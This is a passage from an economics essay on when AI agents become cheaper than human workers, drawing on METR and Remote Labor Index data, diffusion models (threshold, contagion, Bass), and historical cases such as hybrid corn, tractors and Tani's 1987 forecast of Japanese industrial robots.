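Falling prices also limit how far the dispute over current costs can move a parity date. If Ord's highest figure were correct, o3 would cost $350 an hour, against $120 for an engineer. If the price of that ability fell 5-fold to 10-fold a year, it would reach $120 in six to eight months. An ability that starts at a hundred times human cost would take two to three years. The cost of computation alone could delay parity by several years only if new agents started at an enormous multiple of a person's cost, or if prices for their kind of work fell much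 more slowly. METR's data show no starting costs that high, but the wide interval for software means that much slower price declines remain possible.

### Work where the agent is cheaper only at first

*Expenditure Horizon* (METR, July 2026) provides a different kind of cost comparison. Unlike the cost ratio, it includes what the agent spends on experiments. METR set agents to work on the NanoGPT speedrun, a public contest to train a small language model to a fixed standard as quickly as possible. Contestants had already cut the training time from about 45 minutes to under two.

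To work out the cost of human progress, METR interviewed two prolific contributors and had a model estimate the effort behind each past improvement from the code and discussion. Together these suggested that each 1% gain in speed took about 16 hours of work, or roughly $2,500 at $150 an hour. METR then let six agents spend up to $10,000 each. In most runs, experiments used 70% to 90% of the money, so counting only tokens would have missed most of the cost.

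METR rechecked the results and found that GPT-5 and Claude Opus 4.1 had achieved nothing. The other four agents made real gains early and then slowed. An agent's *expenditure horizon* is METR's term for the budget at which a person would have achieved the same gain, and for these four it was between $600 and $3,300. Opus 4.8 had the longest, with a gain of about 1.5%, although the contest's maintainer would have accepted only about 60% of that. METR values all the human work on the contest at about $250,000.

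The break-even budget depends heavily on the assumed cost of human labour. If people need only $1,000 of labour for each 1% gain, Opus 4.8's break-even budget drops from $3,300 to $120, and if they need $10,000, it rises to $14,400. METR also thinks its set-up wasted money, because the agents always had 32 processors available and ran too many experiments. Cheaper experiments would lower the cost of each gain without making the agents' best result much better. The Decoder (2026), an AI news site, adds that METR did not test Fable 5, GPT-5.6 Sol or Opus 5, which came out after the models it tested and could do better.

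An agent that beats a person with its first $1,000 can't do it again with the next $1,000. METR's explanation is that agents find only certain kinds of improvement, and they find most of those in the first run. An employer would do best to pay for the agent until the next dollar would achieve more if spent on a person, and then switch. Open-ended work of this kind has no single parity date. As agents improve, they become the cheaper option for a larger first portion of the job.

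### Freelance projects and office tasks

The *Remote Labor Index* tests agents on real freelance assignments, including architecture, animation, data analysis and web applications. According to Epoch AI's *Remote Labor Index*, its 240 projects represent over 6,000 hours of professional work valued at more than $140,000, or about $24 an hour, a fifth of the rate for Ord's engineer. An agent that cost $13 per hour of human work and never failed would save 89% of the engineer's cost but less than half of the freelancer's. The date of parity therefore depends on whose work the agent replaces as well as the agent's cost.

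Three evaluators compare an agent's result on each project with a professional's version and vote on whether it meets the same standard. Scale Labs reports 94.4% agreement. The automation rate is the share of projects that pass. *Remote Labor Index* (2025) introduced the test and found a rate below 3% for the best agents. The Decoder reports that Fable 5 reached 16.1% eight months later. Some of that increase may come from better supporting software, since the newer models ran with stronger tools, according to the Center for AI Safety's *A Significant Increase in Digital Labor Automation*.

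These rates limit how much a client can spend on an agent and still save money. Suppose the client lets the agent try each project once and hires a freelancer whenever it fails. The client saves money only if the attempt and its review together cost less than the success rate times the freelancer's fee. Scale AI puts the median project at about 11.5 hours of work and $200. The table shows the limit for a $200 project, assuming that agents succeed on it as often as on the others.

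| Agent | Automation rate | Most a client should spend on one attempt and its review |
|---|---|---|
| Best agent at launch, 2025 | 2.5% | $5 |
| Opus 4.6 | 4.2% | $8 |
| GPT-5.5 | 6.3% | $13 |
| Opus 4.8 | 8.3% | $17 |
| Fable 5 | 16.1% | $32 |

Even if the computation were free, $32 would buy less than two hours of a freelancer's time to judge a result that takes a professional more than eleven hours to produce. Many clients could probably judge it in that time, since it's easier to see that an animation is bad than to make a good one, but hardly anyone could do it for $5. The limit rose more than sixfold in eight months because agents succeeded more often, with no change in the price of computation. For work like this, forecasters most need to get the success rate right. A client who could tell in advance which projects suit an agent would do much better than the table suggests.

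Office tasks give a far more favourable result, since judges on GDPval rated a model at least as good as professionals 83% of the time. METR (2026), in a review of ways to measure ability, notes that GDPval also proposed cost measures that combine these ratings with the costs of running the model, expert review and human rework. If review takes a quarter of the time a professional would need to do the task, and a professional redoes the 17% that fall short, the human cost is 42% of the original. The agent saves money as long as review and computation together cost less than 83% of the professional's fee.

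That estimate could be too high or too low. Some results that lost the comparison would still have been usable, and some that won may contain a mistake the judges missed. The gap between 83% and 16% is also partly due to differences in the tasks, since many of the freelance projects require drawings, video or working software. A single parity date for "knowledge work" would average over tasks that agents already do more cheaply than people and tasks where five attempts in six still fail.

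### Why bills rise when tasks get cheaper

A company can pay very little for each task and still have a large computing bill. Watkins (2026), in *AI keeps getting cheaper. Your bill keeps going up*, compares the market to cars sold by model year, in which old abilities quickly become cheap while the newest stay expensive. Firms have a reason to keep buying the newest, since an ability that every competitor can get cheaply gives no lasting advantage. A firm that always moves to the best model pays a rising price for it and never saves money as last year's abilities get cheaper. One commenter on Ord's essay had gone from spending a few hundred dollars a month to a few thousand within a year.

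The volume of work agents do can matter even more than its price. Ten engineers who each work 2,000 hours a year at $120 an hour have a payroll of $2.4 million. At a cost ratio of 3%, an agent does an hour's worth of human work for $3.60, so the computing bill exceeds payroll once agents have done about 667,000 hours' worth, or 33 times what the team could do itself. Agents could reach that volume by running in parallel all night, attempting the same problem in several ways and checking one another's results. If the engineers keep only one run in ten, they still get a little over three times their own output for the same money.

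So a team can spend more on computation than on salaries even when each task costs a small fraction of what a person would charge. Whether the spending is sensible depends on what the extra work is worth, since a report no one needed is a waste even at 3% of the human price. The cost ratio compares an agent with a person the firm would otherwise have paid, but much of what agents do is work the firm wouldn't have hired anyone to do. A large bill therefore doesn't imply that agents have displaced workers.

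A firm may therefore have good reason to cap its spending on agents even where they are far cheaper than its staff. A limit on each task should do little harm, given that METR's horizons grew just as fast when the limit was 1/32 of human cost. A limit on the monthly total, however, forces staff who reach it to stop valuable tasks along with wasteful ones. Deployment then slows for reasons unrelated to the cost of a task, and a forecaster who took the slowdown as evidence that agents were still too expensive would put cost parity too late.

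## How a cost threshold produces an S-curve

Adoption can follow an S-curve even if every buyer is well informed and buys as soon as a technology saves money, as long as buyers have different break-even points and the technology keeps getting cheaper. Economists call this a *threshold model*. In the main alternative, the *contagion model*, the technology would already save nearly everyone money, but people take time to learn about it from earlier users. The two models produce such similar curves that adoption figures alone seldom show which is right. However, they predict different responses to a sudden drop in the price of agents.

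### Thresholds

The economist Paul David came to the threshold model by studying the mechanical reaper, a horse-drawn machine for cutting grain. A reaper saved harvest wages but cost the same on a small farm as on a large one, so it was profitable only above a certain acreage. Farms with a lot of wheat bought first, and smaller farms followed once the reaper had become cheaper relative to wages and its maker, McCormick, had improved the design. In *Zvi Griliches on Diffusion, Lags and Productivity Growth*, David (2003) recalls that most economists in the 1960s attributed slow adoption to ignorance, but even a small farmer who knew all about the reaper was right not to buy one before these changes.

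The same reasoning applies to firms that might buy an invoice agent. Each firm has a break-even price, the most it could pay per year for the agent without losing money. Suppose these prices follow a log-normal distribution, which means that their logarithms form a bell curve, with a standard deviation of *s*. (Stephen Davies, who developed the threshold model further in 1979, worked with distributions of this kind.) Suppose also that the agent's price falls at a constant rate *g*, so that its logarithm drops by *g* every year. A firm adopts when the price falls below its break-even point, which gives:

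share adopted = Φ(*g*(*t* − *t*₅₀)/*s*)

Φ is the cumulative normal distribution, and *t*₅₀ is the year in which the price reaches the median firm's break-even point. The price moves down through the bell curve at a steady speed. It passes a few firms in the upper tail, then many in the middle, then a few in the lower tail, so the running total of firms passed forms an S-curve.

The middle 80% of a bell curve spans 2.56 standard deviations, so adoption takes 2.56*s*/*g* years to go from 10% to 90%. If *s* is 1, a firm at the top of that range can pay about 13 times as much as a firm at the bottom, so the price has to fall 13-fold. That takes about 3.7 years if the price halves every year and about 24 years if it falls 10% a year. In the table, the agent is assumed to cost $100,000 a year today, and the median firm to break even at $20,000.

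| Years from now | Price if it halves yearly | Firms adopting | Price if it falls 10% a year | Firms adopting |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | $100,000 | 5% | $100,000 | 5% |
| 1 | $50,000 | 18% | $90,000 | 7% |
| 2 | $25,000 | 41% | $81,000 | 8% |
| 3 | $12,500 | 68% | $72,900 | 10% |
| 4 | $6,250 | 88% | $65,610 | 12% |
| 5 | $3,125 | 97% | $59,049 | 14% |

The formula uses the rate at which the *whole* cost falls, but forecasters can easily use the rate for computation alone by mistake. In the earlier worked example, computation made up $13 of a $103 cost per accepted result. If the price of computation fell fivefold in a year, the total would fall by 10%, and a second fivefold drop would take off 2% more. A forecaster who put the fivefold drop into the formula would predict an S-curve of about a year and a half. The total cost would actually fall at a rate closer to the 24-year case in the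 first year, and more slowly after that, unless agents also failed less often or needed less review.

Break-even points can also move. When wages rise, a labour-saving machine becomes worth more to everyone, and David shows that the rate of this increase adds to the rate at which the cost falls. If the agent gets 10% cheaper each year and break-even prices rise 3% a year, the 24 years become 19.

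### Contagion

Now suppose that the agent would save money for every firm, but that a firm adopts only after hearing about it from a user. Let *D* be the share of firms that have adopted. If firms meet at random, the rate at which users meet non-users is proportional to *D*(1 − *D*). With a constant *k* for how often firms meet and how often a meeting persuades, adoption grows at the rate:

d*D*/d*t* = *kD*(1 − *D*)

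Growth is slow at first because there are few users to learn from, and slow at the end because there are few firms left to persuade. The solution is the logistic curve:

*D* = 1/(1 + e^(−*k*(*t* − *t*₅₀)))

The logarithm of the odds, ln(*D*/(1 − *D*)), therefore rises in a straight line with slope *k*. It is −2.20 at 10% adoption and +2.20 at 90%, so logistic adoption takes 4.39/*k* years to rise from 10% to 90%. If only a share *K* of firms will ever adopt, (1 − *D*) becomes (1 − *D*/*K*), and the curve levels off at *K*.

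A logistic can't start from zero, because with no users there is nobody to learn from. Frank Bass's 1969 model fixes this by adding buyers who adopt without any example to follow:

d*D*/d*t* = (*a* + *bD*)(1 − *D*)

The innovation term, *a*, is the rate at which non-users adopt on their own, perhaps because of advertising. The imitation term, *b*, measures how strongly existing users influence them. The equation reduces to the logistic when *a* is zero. If *b* is zero, adoption is fastest at launch and there is no S-curve. When *b* is larger than *a*, new adoptions peak after ln(*b*/*a*)/(*a* + *b*) years. With *a* at 0.01 and *b* at 0.5, the peak comes 7.7 years after launch. Doubling *a* to 0.02 brings the peak forward by about 1.5 years, to 6.2 years after launch.

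Geroski's *Models of Technology Diffusion* describes contagion as the most common explanation of the S-curve in the research literature and the threshold model as the main alternative.

### Why the data seldom tell them apart

If a threshold curve and a logistic contagion curve agree at 10% and 90% adoption, they are never more than about 1.1 percentage points apart. The relative gap is larger at the beginning. When the threshold curve is at 0.1%, the logistic curve is already at about 0.5%. But figures for the first few users are usually the least reliable in the series, and researchers often throw them out.

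Different causes can produce the same S-curve, so better adoption data wouldn't necessarily reveal which one produced it. David shows that if break-even points follow a log-logistic distribution, which resembles the log-normal, the threshold model produces an exact logistic. The slope *k* is then the rate at which the cost falls, multiplied by a measure of how tightly the break-even points cluster. Suppose *k* is estimated at 1.19, which means adoption takes 3.7 years to rise from 10% to 90%. The cost may be halving every year while break-even points span a 13-fold range, or falling 10% a year while they span a 1.5-fold range. It is also possible that every firm has the same break-even point and is learning from its neighbours.

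Metcalfe, in *Ed Mansfield and the Diffusion of Innovation*, concludes that nobody can deduce the process behind a diffusion curve from its shape. He adds that even a real contagion process may not follow a logistic curve, because its speed and ceiling can change along the way. To tell the explanations apart, researchers need other evidence, such as which users adopted first and how adoption responded to price changes.

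### Hybrid corn

In *Hybrid Corn*, Griliches (1957) fitted logistic curves to the share of corn acreage planted with hybrid seed in 31 American states and 132 smaller districts. He summarized each curve by a starting date, a slope and a ceiling. In Iowa the slope was 1.02, so hybrids went from 10% to 90% of the acreage in a little over four years. In Tennessee the slope was 0.34 and the ceiling was only 80%, which implies that hybrids took about 13 years to go from 10% to 90% of that ceiling.

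Alabama reached the 10% mark about 12 years after Iowa. Griliches warned against blaming southern farmers for this, because breeders had to develop hybrids separately for each region and the South had no satisfactory ones before the mid-1940s. Seed companies went first to where they could sell the most seed. A forecaster who attributes the years before a usable product existed to buyers' delay will make buyers look much slower than they are.

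To explain the slopes and ceilings, Griliches used earlier yields and corn acres per farm as measures of profit. Hybrids raised yields by roughly 20%, so farmers whose land already produced a lot of corn gained the most bushels per acre, and those with more acres of corn gained the most overall. These two measures accounted for 66% of the variation in slopes among states and 71% of the variation in ceilings. For ceilings in the smaller districts, the figure was only 39%, even with a measure of capital added. Low ceilings made sense because some farms grew just a little corn on poor land to feed a cow and a few chickens, and had no use for more.

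The fits deserve some caution because the Department of Agriculture had told its statisticians to adjust doubtful figures with a growth curve. Griliches reviewed the correspondence and concluded that farmers' actual answers had influenced the figures much more than the curve had.

These results fit either explanation. Griliches thought that farmers noticed a large gain sooner than a small one, which is a contagion argument. David replied that the farms weren't alike. Hybrids needed fertiliser, more water and better weed control to reach their potential, and a family that switched completely also needed enough cash or credit to survive a bad harvest. Some farmers could therefore have been right to refuse hybrids even if they were well informed about them.

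I find Kansas hard to explain with seed costs alone.

 

Griliches estimated that farmers there earned 300% to 1,000% on the extra cost of the seed, but adoption still took about ten years to go from 10% to 90% of its ceiling. Most farmers must have been far past break-even on seed before they adopted it, so either they didn't yet know or believe this, or the fertiliser, water and credit cost them far more than the seed did. Returns that large would also explain why yearly changes in corn and seed prices had almost no visible effect on adoption. Griliches was later not entirely happy that his curves made adoption depend on time, and he had tried a version driven directly by profitability in an appendix to his thesis.

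### Machines in industry

Mansfield (1961), in *Technical Change and the Rate of Imitation*, studied how quickly twelve innovations spread from firm to firm in four industries. He assumed that the share of holdouts who adopt in a given period depends on how many firms have already adopted, how profitable the innovation is and how large an investment it needs. With some simplification, this means that adoption follows a logistic curve. According to Metcalfe, it took five to ten years on average for half the firms in an industry to start using an innovation, and profitability and investment cost explained about 90% of the differences in speed.

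The nine-tenths figure is less impressive than it sounds because, as Stokey (2018) notes, the equation also includes a constant for each industry, which makes six fitted numbers for twelve innovations. David objects that the effect of profitability came from innovations that needed expensive equipment, and that Mansfield's measures probably rose with the size of the firm's output. Large firms would also be the first to pass a threshold, so the result is weaker evidence for contagion than Mansfield's model suggests.

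Mansfield also found that firms take years to fully switch to a new technology after first adopting it. Of 30 railroads that switched to diesel locomotives, over 70% took more than eight years to complete the change, and 10% took more than 14. The share of firms that own at least one diesel would therefore be much higher than the share of trains that diesels pull. Researchers have since applied the model to dozens of innovations, and Mansfield used it for industrial robots in *Robots and the Imitation Process* (1990).

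### Tractors without friction

American farmers bought tractors slowly from 1910 and much faster after 1940. Yet the average tractor cost about as much in the 1920s, adjusted for inflation, as in the 1940s and 1950s, so farmers seemed to have ignored a good machine for twenty years. Sally Clarke applied a threshold model to the Corn Belt and estimated that for every farmer who owned a tractor in 1929, another should have bought one but hadn't.

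Manuelli and Seshadri (2014), in *Frictionless Technology Diffusion*, argue that the farmers were right to wait. In their model, farmers know everything, can rent any machine and choose the cheapest mix of tractors, horses and labour each year. The model has no contagion, and farms don't need to differ because each can replace its horses gradually. They ran the model with actual prices, wages and interest rates, along with an index of tractor quality built from the features and prices of nearly every tractor model sold between 1919 and 1955.

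Two changes explain most of the delay. The quality index more than doubled between 1920 and 1955, so a farmer in the 1950s got a much better machine for a similar price. Farm wages, after inflation, fell by half between 1930 and 1934 and then doubled between 1940 and 1950. Horses needed more labour than tractors, so they stayed competitive until wages rose. When Manuelli and Seshadri held wages at their 1910 level, the model predicted about 30% too few tractors in the late 1950s. The shortfall was severe when they held quality at its 1910 level instead.

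The model follows the S-curve closely, partly because Manuelli and Seshadri chose its parameters to match the number of tractors relative to output in 1910 and 1960, and adjusted productivity so that farm output matched in between. Farm employment and land prices are a better test because the model wasn't fitted to them. Its figures have a correlation of 0.73 with actual farm employment and 0.67 with actual land prices. It does worse on horses, which disappear too quickly after 1940 in the model. It also takes the improvement in tractors as given, though manufacturers might have improved them sooner if more farmers had been buying.

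*Scale versus Scope in the Diffusion of New Technology* adds that early tractors could do only a few kinds of field work. Farmers adopted them quickly for those jobs, but adoption grew further only after more versatile machines arrived. A single S-curve for "tractors" therefore combines several curves that started at different times, and the same could easily be true of "agents".

None of this rules out learning from others. In *External Learning Opportunities and the Diffusion of Process Innovations to Small Firms*, Kelley and Brooks used a 1987 survey of American metalworking and machinery plants to study the adoption of programmable machine tools. After accounting for cost incentives and the firms' own capabilities, they found that small firms were more likely to have adopted the tools if they had good outside sources of technical knowledge, such as equipment vendors, customers or trade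 associations. Some of those firms may have sought out the contacts because they already planned to buy, but the survey still provides evidence about learning that an adoption curve can't.

### What a sudden price cut would do

In the invoice example, the agent costs $50,000 one year from now, and 18% of firms use it. If a vendor cuts the price to $12,500 overnight, adoption under the threshold model jumps to 68% as soon as firms can sign the contracts, two years earlier than it would have without the price cut.

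Under contagion, the price cut doesn't itself add users for others to learn from. Even if it makes the agent attractive enough to double *k* from 1.19 to 2.38, adoption is only about 21% a month later and takes nearly a year to reach 68%. If the cut doesn't change *k*, adoption takes almost two years to reach 68%, the same as without the cut.

Nuclear power is closer to the threshold pattern. It supplied less than 4% of American electricity in 1971, 11% in 1980 and around 20% by 1990. Manuelli and Seshadri attribute the rise to the 1970s oil shock, which made the alternative more expensive, and point out that the United States stopped building reactors when oil became cheap again. The cost of storing waste also played a part in the halt, but contagion doesn't explain why adoption would stop when a rival's price falls.

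Most markets probably involve both processes. Cost determines how many firms would gain from an agent, and information affects how soon those firms act. In the invoice example, the price cut would then immediately raise the share of firms that would gain from 18% to 68%, and actual adoption would climb towards that share over the following months or years. A forecaster needs to estimate the two processes separately. Past adoption figures can't provide both estimates, because the slope of the adoption curve reflects the combined effect.

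If suppliers learn from each sale, early purchases also make the technology cheaper for later buyers, so adoption in a threshold model speeds up even without imitation. David shows that this process can also stall partway, or fail to start because the first machines are too expensive for any firm, even if it would have continued once enough firms had bought.

### The value of waiting

A buyer may sensibly put off a profitable purchase because a cheaper or better version is coming. In David's threshold model, a firm that waits a little longer loses the savings the machine would have made in the meantime, but it earns interest on the money it hasn't spent and benefits from the fall in the machine's price. It should buy only when the savings are larger than the interest and the price drop combined.

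Suppose a machine costs $100,000, would save a firm $15,000 a year forever, and gets 20% cheaper each year. At 5% interest, those savings are worth $300,000 today, three times the price. But waiting a year earns the firm $5,000 in interest and cuts the price by $20,000, while the firm gives up only $15,000 in savings. The firm does best to wait until the price falls to about $60,000. The purchase first became profitable when the machine cost $300,000, so the firm buys seven or eight years later, even with full information and no obstacles. The gap would be shorter for a machine that wore out.

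If every firm reasons this way and the price keeps falling at the same rate, the S-curve shifts later but keeps its shape. A forecaster can therefore predict some of the adoption lag from how fast the technology improves.

Firms usually pay for an agent's computation as they use it, so they gain nothing by delaying that spending, but waiting can reduce the set-up cost. In the earlier worked example, the agent saved $137 per use and cost $50,000 to connect to the firm's software, so a firm with 100 uses a year would recover the set-up cost in under four years. But if better agents will halve that cost within a year, waiting saves $27,500 including interest, and only a firm with more than about 200 uses a year should adopt now. If progress stalled, the firm with 100 uses would have no reason to wait for a cheaper set-up, so adoption could speed up just as agents stopped improving.

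## Industrial robots: a forecast that can be checked

A 1987 forecast of Japan's factory robots, based on robot prices and wages, came within 6% of the number the country's robot association reported for 1995. The forecast is much less accurate when it and the count cover the same kinds of machine over the same number of years. Sales also went through a boom and a slump that the forecast didn't include and that robot prices don't explain.

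The forecast comes from *Future Penetration of Advanced Industrial Robots in the Japanese Manufacturing Industry* (Tani, 1987), a working paper from the International Institute for Applied Systems Analysis in Austria. It is a good test of cost-based forecasting because Tani compared a robot's price with a worker's wage, assumed the price would fall as production grew, and published figures for 1990 and 1995.

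### From prices and wages to robots

Tani's forecast covered only the robots that the Japan Industrial Robot Association called advanced. These were numerically controlled robots, "intelligent" robots, and playback robots, which repeat movements an operator has shown them. He left out hand-operated manipulators and simpler machines that step through a set sequence. He assumed that a robot lasts about seven years.

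The model has no single date of cost parity. Manufacturers buy robots until the last one costs as much per year as the labour it replaces. The first robots go to jobs where each saves a lot of labour, and as robots get cheaper they become worth buying for jobs where they save less. With *P* for the price of a robot, *W* for a year's wages, *U* for the number of robots and *L* for the number of workers, Tani estimated:

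ln(*P*/*W*) = −0.772 − 0.283 ln(*U*/*L*)

Dividing 1 by 0.283 gives 3.5, so a 1% fall in the relative price raises the number of robots per worker by about 3.5%. If the relative price halves, robots per worker rise almost twelvefold.

By the model's estimates, a robot cost 3.4 years of a worker's wages in 1981 and 2.2 years in 1985. A complete installation cost about twice as much as the robot. If a firm's annual cost was a third of the installation cost, it paid about one and a half workers' wages a year for a robot in 1985. Many firms could still save money, because the average robot did the work of about two people.

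Tani combined this equation with a learning curve, in which the price fell 9.6% each time cumulative production doubled. Higher sales therefore lowered the price, which raised sales further. The average price had dropped from 12.6 million yen in 1980 to 7.7 million in 1985. For the forecast, he assumed that manufacturing output would grow 5% a year and wages 2%, and that exports and sales outside manufacturing would stay at 35% of sales to Japanese manufacturers. This base case gave about 154,000 advanced robots in 1990 and 365,200 in 1995.

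The price equation has an R² of 0.99, but it is fitted to only six annual observations, from 1980 to 1985. Over those years the relative price kept falling and the number of robots kept rising, and almost any two series that move so steadily will fit each other well. The 3.5% attributed to price therefore also includes the effects of everything else that persuaded firms to buy, such as better robots and earlier users' good experience.

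Later estimates, which use more data, are lower than Tani's. *Robots and Employment* (Adachi, Kawaguchi and Saito, 2022) compared Japanese industries between 1978 and 2017. Carmakers mostly used welding robots, whose price fell a lot, while electronics firms mostly used assembly robots, whose price fell less. A 1% fall in price raised the number of robots by 1.54% and employment by 0.44%, so robots per worker rose by only about 1.1%. *Robots and Wage Polarization* (Adachi, 2024) measured how readily American employers substitute robots for people within an occupation, which is closer to what Tani estimated. The response to a 1% fall in price was around 2% overall and around 3% in production and material-moving jobs. Tani's figure is high, though not absurd for factory work.

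### Forecasts from 117,500 to 1,184,000

Tani reran the model with different assumptions. Changing output growth to zero or 10% moved the 1995 forecast by about 11%, and changing the share of exports and other outside sales moved it by about 20%. Wage growth mattered far more. The model forecast that Japan would have 1,184,000 advanced robots in 1995 if wages grew 4% a year instead of 2%, and 117,500 if they didn't grow at all.

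Wages that grow 4% a year are 21% higher after ten years than wages that grow 2%. That difference would roughly double the number of robots by the price equation alone, but it more than triples the number in the full model, because the extra sales also move robots further down the learning curve. A forecaster using this model would have needed to know Japanese wage growth over the next decade to within a fraction of a percentage point, and nobody knew it that precisely.

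Tani thought the model was too sensitive to wages, and noted that robot prices tend to rise with wages in the long run. He tried a second version that applied the learning curve to the ratio of price to wage, so he no longer had to forecast wages. It fitted 1981 to 1985 less well and gave 155,000 robots in 1995, well under half the base case. Both versions used the same historical data and differed mainly in whether learning lowers a robot's price or its price relative to a worker's wage.

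Tani compared these results with two forecasts that didn't use costs. The robot association had surveyed users and expected 161,600 advanced robots in 1990 and 327,400 in 1995. A plain logistic curve fitted to past numbers levelled off at 141,600 robots. The curve fitted the early years almost perfectly, with an R² above 0.999, but Tani could learn very little about the ceiling from that fit.

### What Japan had in 1995

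Kassler (1996), in *News from the International Federation of Robotics*, gives the association's estimate that Japan installed 387,290 robots between 1986 and 1995. This total covers ten years of sales, while Tani's forecast covers about seven, so it supports the base case less strongly than it appears to.

Removing the first three years requires an estimate. Japan's stock grew by about 26,000 robots in 1985, and *UN World Robot Statistics 1999* (2000) reports that installations peaked at over 60,000 in 1990. Firms probably installed 80,000 to 120,000 robots from 1986 to 1988, depending on how quickly sales rose between 1985 and 1990. That leaves roughly 270,000 to 310,000 for 1989 to 1995.

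The kinds of machine counted also differ. Tani's *International Comparisons of Industrial Robot Penetration* (1987) gives 65,513 advanced robots for Japan in 1985, but 93,000 when it includes sequence machines that users can reprogram. The advanced types were about 70% of the wider count. The figure to compare with Tani's forecast is as low as 190,000 if that share still held in 1995, and as high as 310,000 if the simpler machines had disappeared by then. Tani expected most growth after 1985 to come from advanced robots, which makes the upper half of the range more likely.

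Machines that place components on circuit boards add more uncertainty. According to Kusuda's *A History of Japanese Industrial Robotics*, the association counts them as robots, but some other statistics exclude them. Tani used the association's shipment figures, so these machines are probably in both his forecast and the outcome. If they were missing from his data, the comparable figure for 1995 would be even lower.

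| Forecast for 1995 | Advanced robots | Against the reported 387,290 | Against a comparable 190,000 to 310,000 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Tani, wages grow 4% | 1,184,000 | 3 times too high | 4 to 6 times too high |
| Tani, base case | 365,200 | 6% too low | 18% to 92% too high |
| Robot association | 327,400 | 15% too low | 6% to 72% too high |
| Tani, second version | 155,000 | 60% too low | 18% to 50% too low |
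| Logistic ceiling | 141,600 | 63% too low | 25% to 54% too low |
| Tani, no wage growth | 117,500 | 70% too low | 38% to 62% too low |

The association's forecast was probably the closest. It was closest if the comparable figure was above about 241,000, and Tani's second version was closest if the figure was lower. The base case was not the closest for any figure in the range. The association asked users about their plans, so its success gives little support to cost models.

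### A boom and a slump

The same arithmetic gives a stock of roughly 210,000 to 280,000 robots of all kinds at the end of 1990, including at least about 150,000 of the advanced types. So the base case was probably too low for 1990, at 154,000, and too high for 1995.

Tani's forecasts for 1990 and 1995 implied that Japan's stock would grow by about 42,000 robots a year, on top of replacing those that wore out. But according to UN statistics, installations, including replacements, fell below 30,000 in 1994 and recovered only to 36,563 in 1995. Firms bought more robots in the late 1980s than Tani expected and far fewer in the 1990s, so the errors partly cancelled out.

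Robots kept getting cheaper during the slump. Kassler reports their average price fell from $108,000 in 1991 to $82,000 in 1995, a drop of 24%. By Tani's price equation, that should have multiplied robots per worker by about 2.6, even without a rise in wages. But Japan's total stock of robots grew by less than 50% between 1990 and 1995. The comparison is rough because the price is a worldwide average in dollars, but the gap is much too large to be explained by that.

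The forecast missed partly because Tani assumed the whole installation would get cheaper at the same rate as the robot. By 1995 the robot typically made up only 30% of the cost of a working cell, according to Kassler. If the other equipment cost the same as before, the 24% drop in the robot's price cut the cost of the cell by about 9%. The price equation then predicts 38% more robots per worker, which is much closer to what happened. Forecasters who use the price of computation to predict when firms will deploy AI agents risk the same mistake.

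Weak demand caused the rest of the slump. Kusuda, a former director at the robot maker Yaskawa, attributes the growth of the 1980s to heavy investment and an extreme sense of labour shortage, and the stagnation of the 1990s to the collapse of Japan's asset bubble. Carmakers stopped expanding at home and built factories abroad, and by 1999 exports made up 53% of robot shipments by value. In the model, more exports raise the number of robots in Japan because they speed up learning and lower the price, but many of the actual exports equipped factories that Japanese companies might once have built at home.

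Kodaira's *Systematic Survey on Industrial Robots* (2024) adds that customers demanded steep price cuts after the bubble burst, which drove some robot makers out of business. In Tani's learning curve, prices fall because production grows. In the 1990s weak demand pushed prices down instead, so a low price was no longer a sign of a growing market.

### Since 1995

Japan's stock of robots was just over 410,000 in 1998, according to the UN statistics, and firms retired more robots than they installed that year. Sales recovered to almost 47,000 in 2000 and then fell to 28,400 in 2001, the lowest since the mid-1980s, according to *2001 was a record year for robot investment in Europe*.

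More recent figures leave out the circuit-board machines, so they don't continue the older series. On this narrower count, *Robots Japan delivers 52 percent of global supply*, from the International Federation of Robotics (IFR), an industry body, gives a decline in the stock of about 1% a year between 2011 and 2016. *Operational stock of industrial robots at year-end in selected countries*, from the robot association, now called JARA, gives 286,554 robots for 2015. JARA's count then rose every year, to 374,038 in 2020 and 450,455 in 2024. So in 2020 Japan had barely more robots on this count than Tani's base case gave for 1995.

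Even these totals depend on how long robots last. The economist Kawaguchi, who co-wrote the study of Japanese industries, calculates stocks from the association's shipments by assuming that firms scrap every robot after 12 years. If sales held steady at 40,000 a year, that rule would give a stock of 480,000, while Tani's seven years would give 280,000. A forecaster who predicted sales correctly could therefore still be wrong about the stock by about 70%. Forecasts of annual sales are easier to check because they don't require an assumption about how long robots last.

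The industry's own sales forecasts were poor in the 1990s. Kassler reports that in 1996 the IFR expected worldwide sales of 143,000 robots in 1999. Actual sales were about 80,000, judging by sales of almost 99,000 in 2000 after growth of 24%. The UN later predicted that Japanese sales would recover to 43,000 by 2002, and suggested that adoption might go faster than projected because robots were getting cheaper relative to labour, an argument much like Tani's. Japanese sales passed 43,000 in 2000, two years early, but fell by nearly 40% the following year.

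### How far behind Japan?

Tani's second paper measures adoption lags between countries. He compared robots per manufacturing worker from 1974 to 1985, this time including the reprogrammable sequence machines. He fitted a single growth rate of about 47% a year to six countries and expressed each country's gap as years behind Japan.

| Country | Years behind Japan |
|---|---|
| United States | 4.3 |
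| West Germany | 4.9 |
| Italy | 5.8 |
| France | 6.3 |
| United Kingdom | 7.5 |

The curve fits well, with an R² of 0.96 on 51 observations, and Tani suggested using the lags to predict adoption in the slower countries. But a lag in years depends on how fast adoption is growing. On Tani's curve, the United States had about a fifth of Japan's robots per worker. That gap takes 4.3 years to close at 47% annual growth, but nearly 18 years at 10%.

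Growth did slow down. Japan had 7.5 robots per thousand manufacturing workers in 1985. The United States would have needed about 145,000 robots to match that with its 1985 workforce, and with a lag of 4.3 years it would have had them around 1989 or 1990. The UN projection for 2002 was only 120,000 American robots. Even if a smaller workforce meant that fewer robots were enough, the lag had grown to well over a decade. Forecasters who measure one industry's or country's lag behind another in using AI agents while use is growing very quickly everywhere should expect that lag to lengthen in the same way once growth slows.

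Tani also asked whether high wages explained why some countries had more robots. Across seven countries in 1984, wages accounted for 81% of the variation in robots per worker (both on logarithmic scales). When he added the United States, the figure fell to 19%. American manufacturing wages were the highest of the eight, at $9.19 an hour, but the country had only 0.75 robots per thousand workers, compared with 5.6 in Japan. The line fitted to the other seven countries predicted about 16.5 per thousand for the United States.

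He blamed the strong dollar, which made American wages look high in 1984. The United States would be on the line at a rate of 124 yen to the dollar. The actual rate was about 238 in 1984 and close to 124 by late 1987. I don't think this is a good defense of the result, because a strong dollar also made imported robots cheaper for American firms, giving them more reason to buy.

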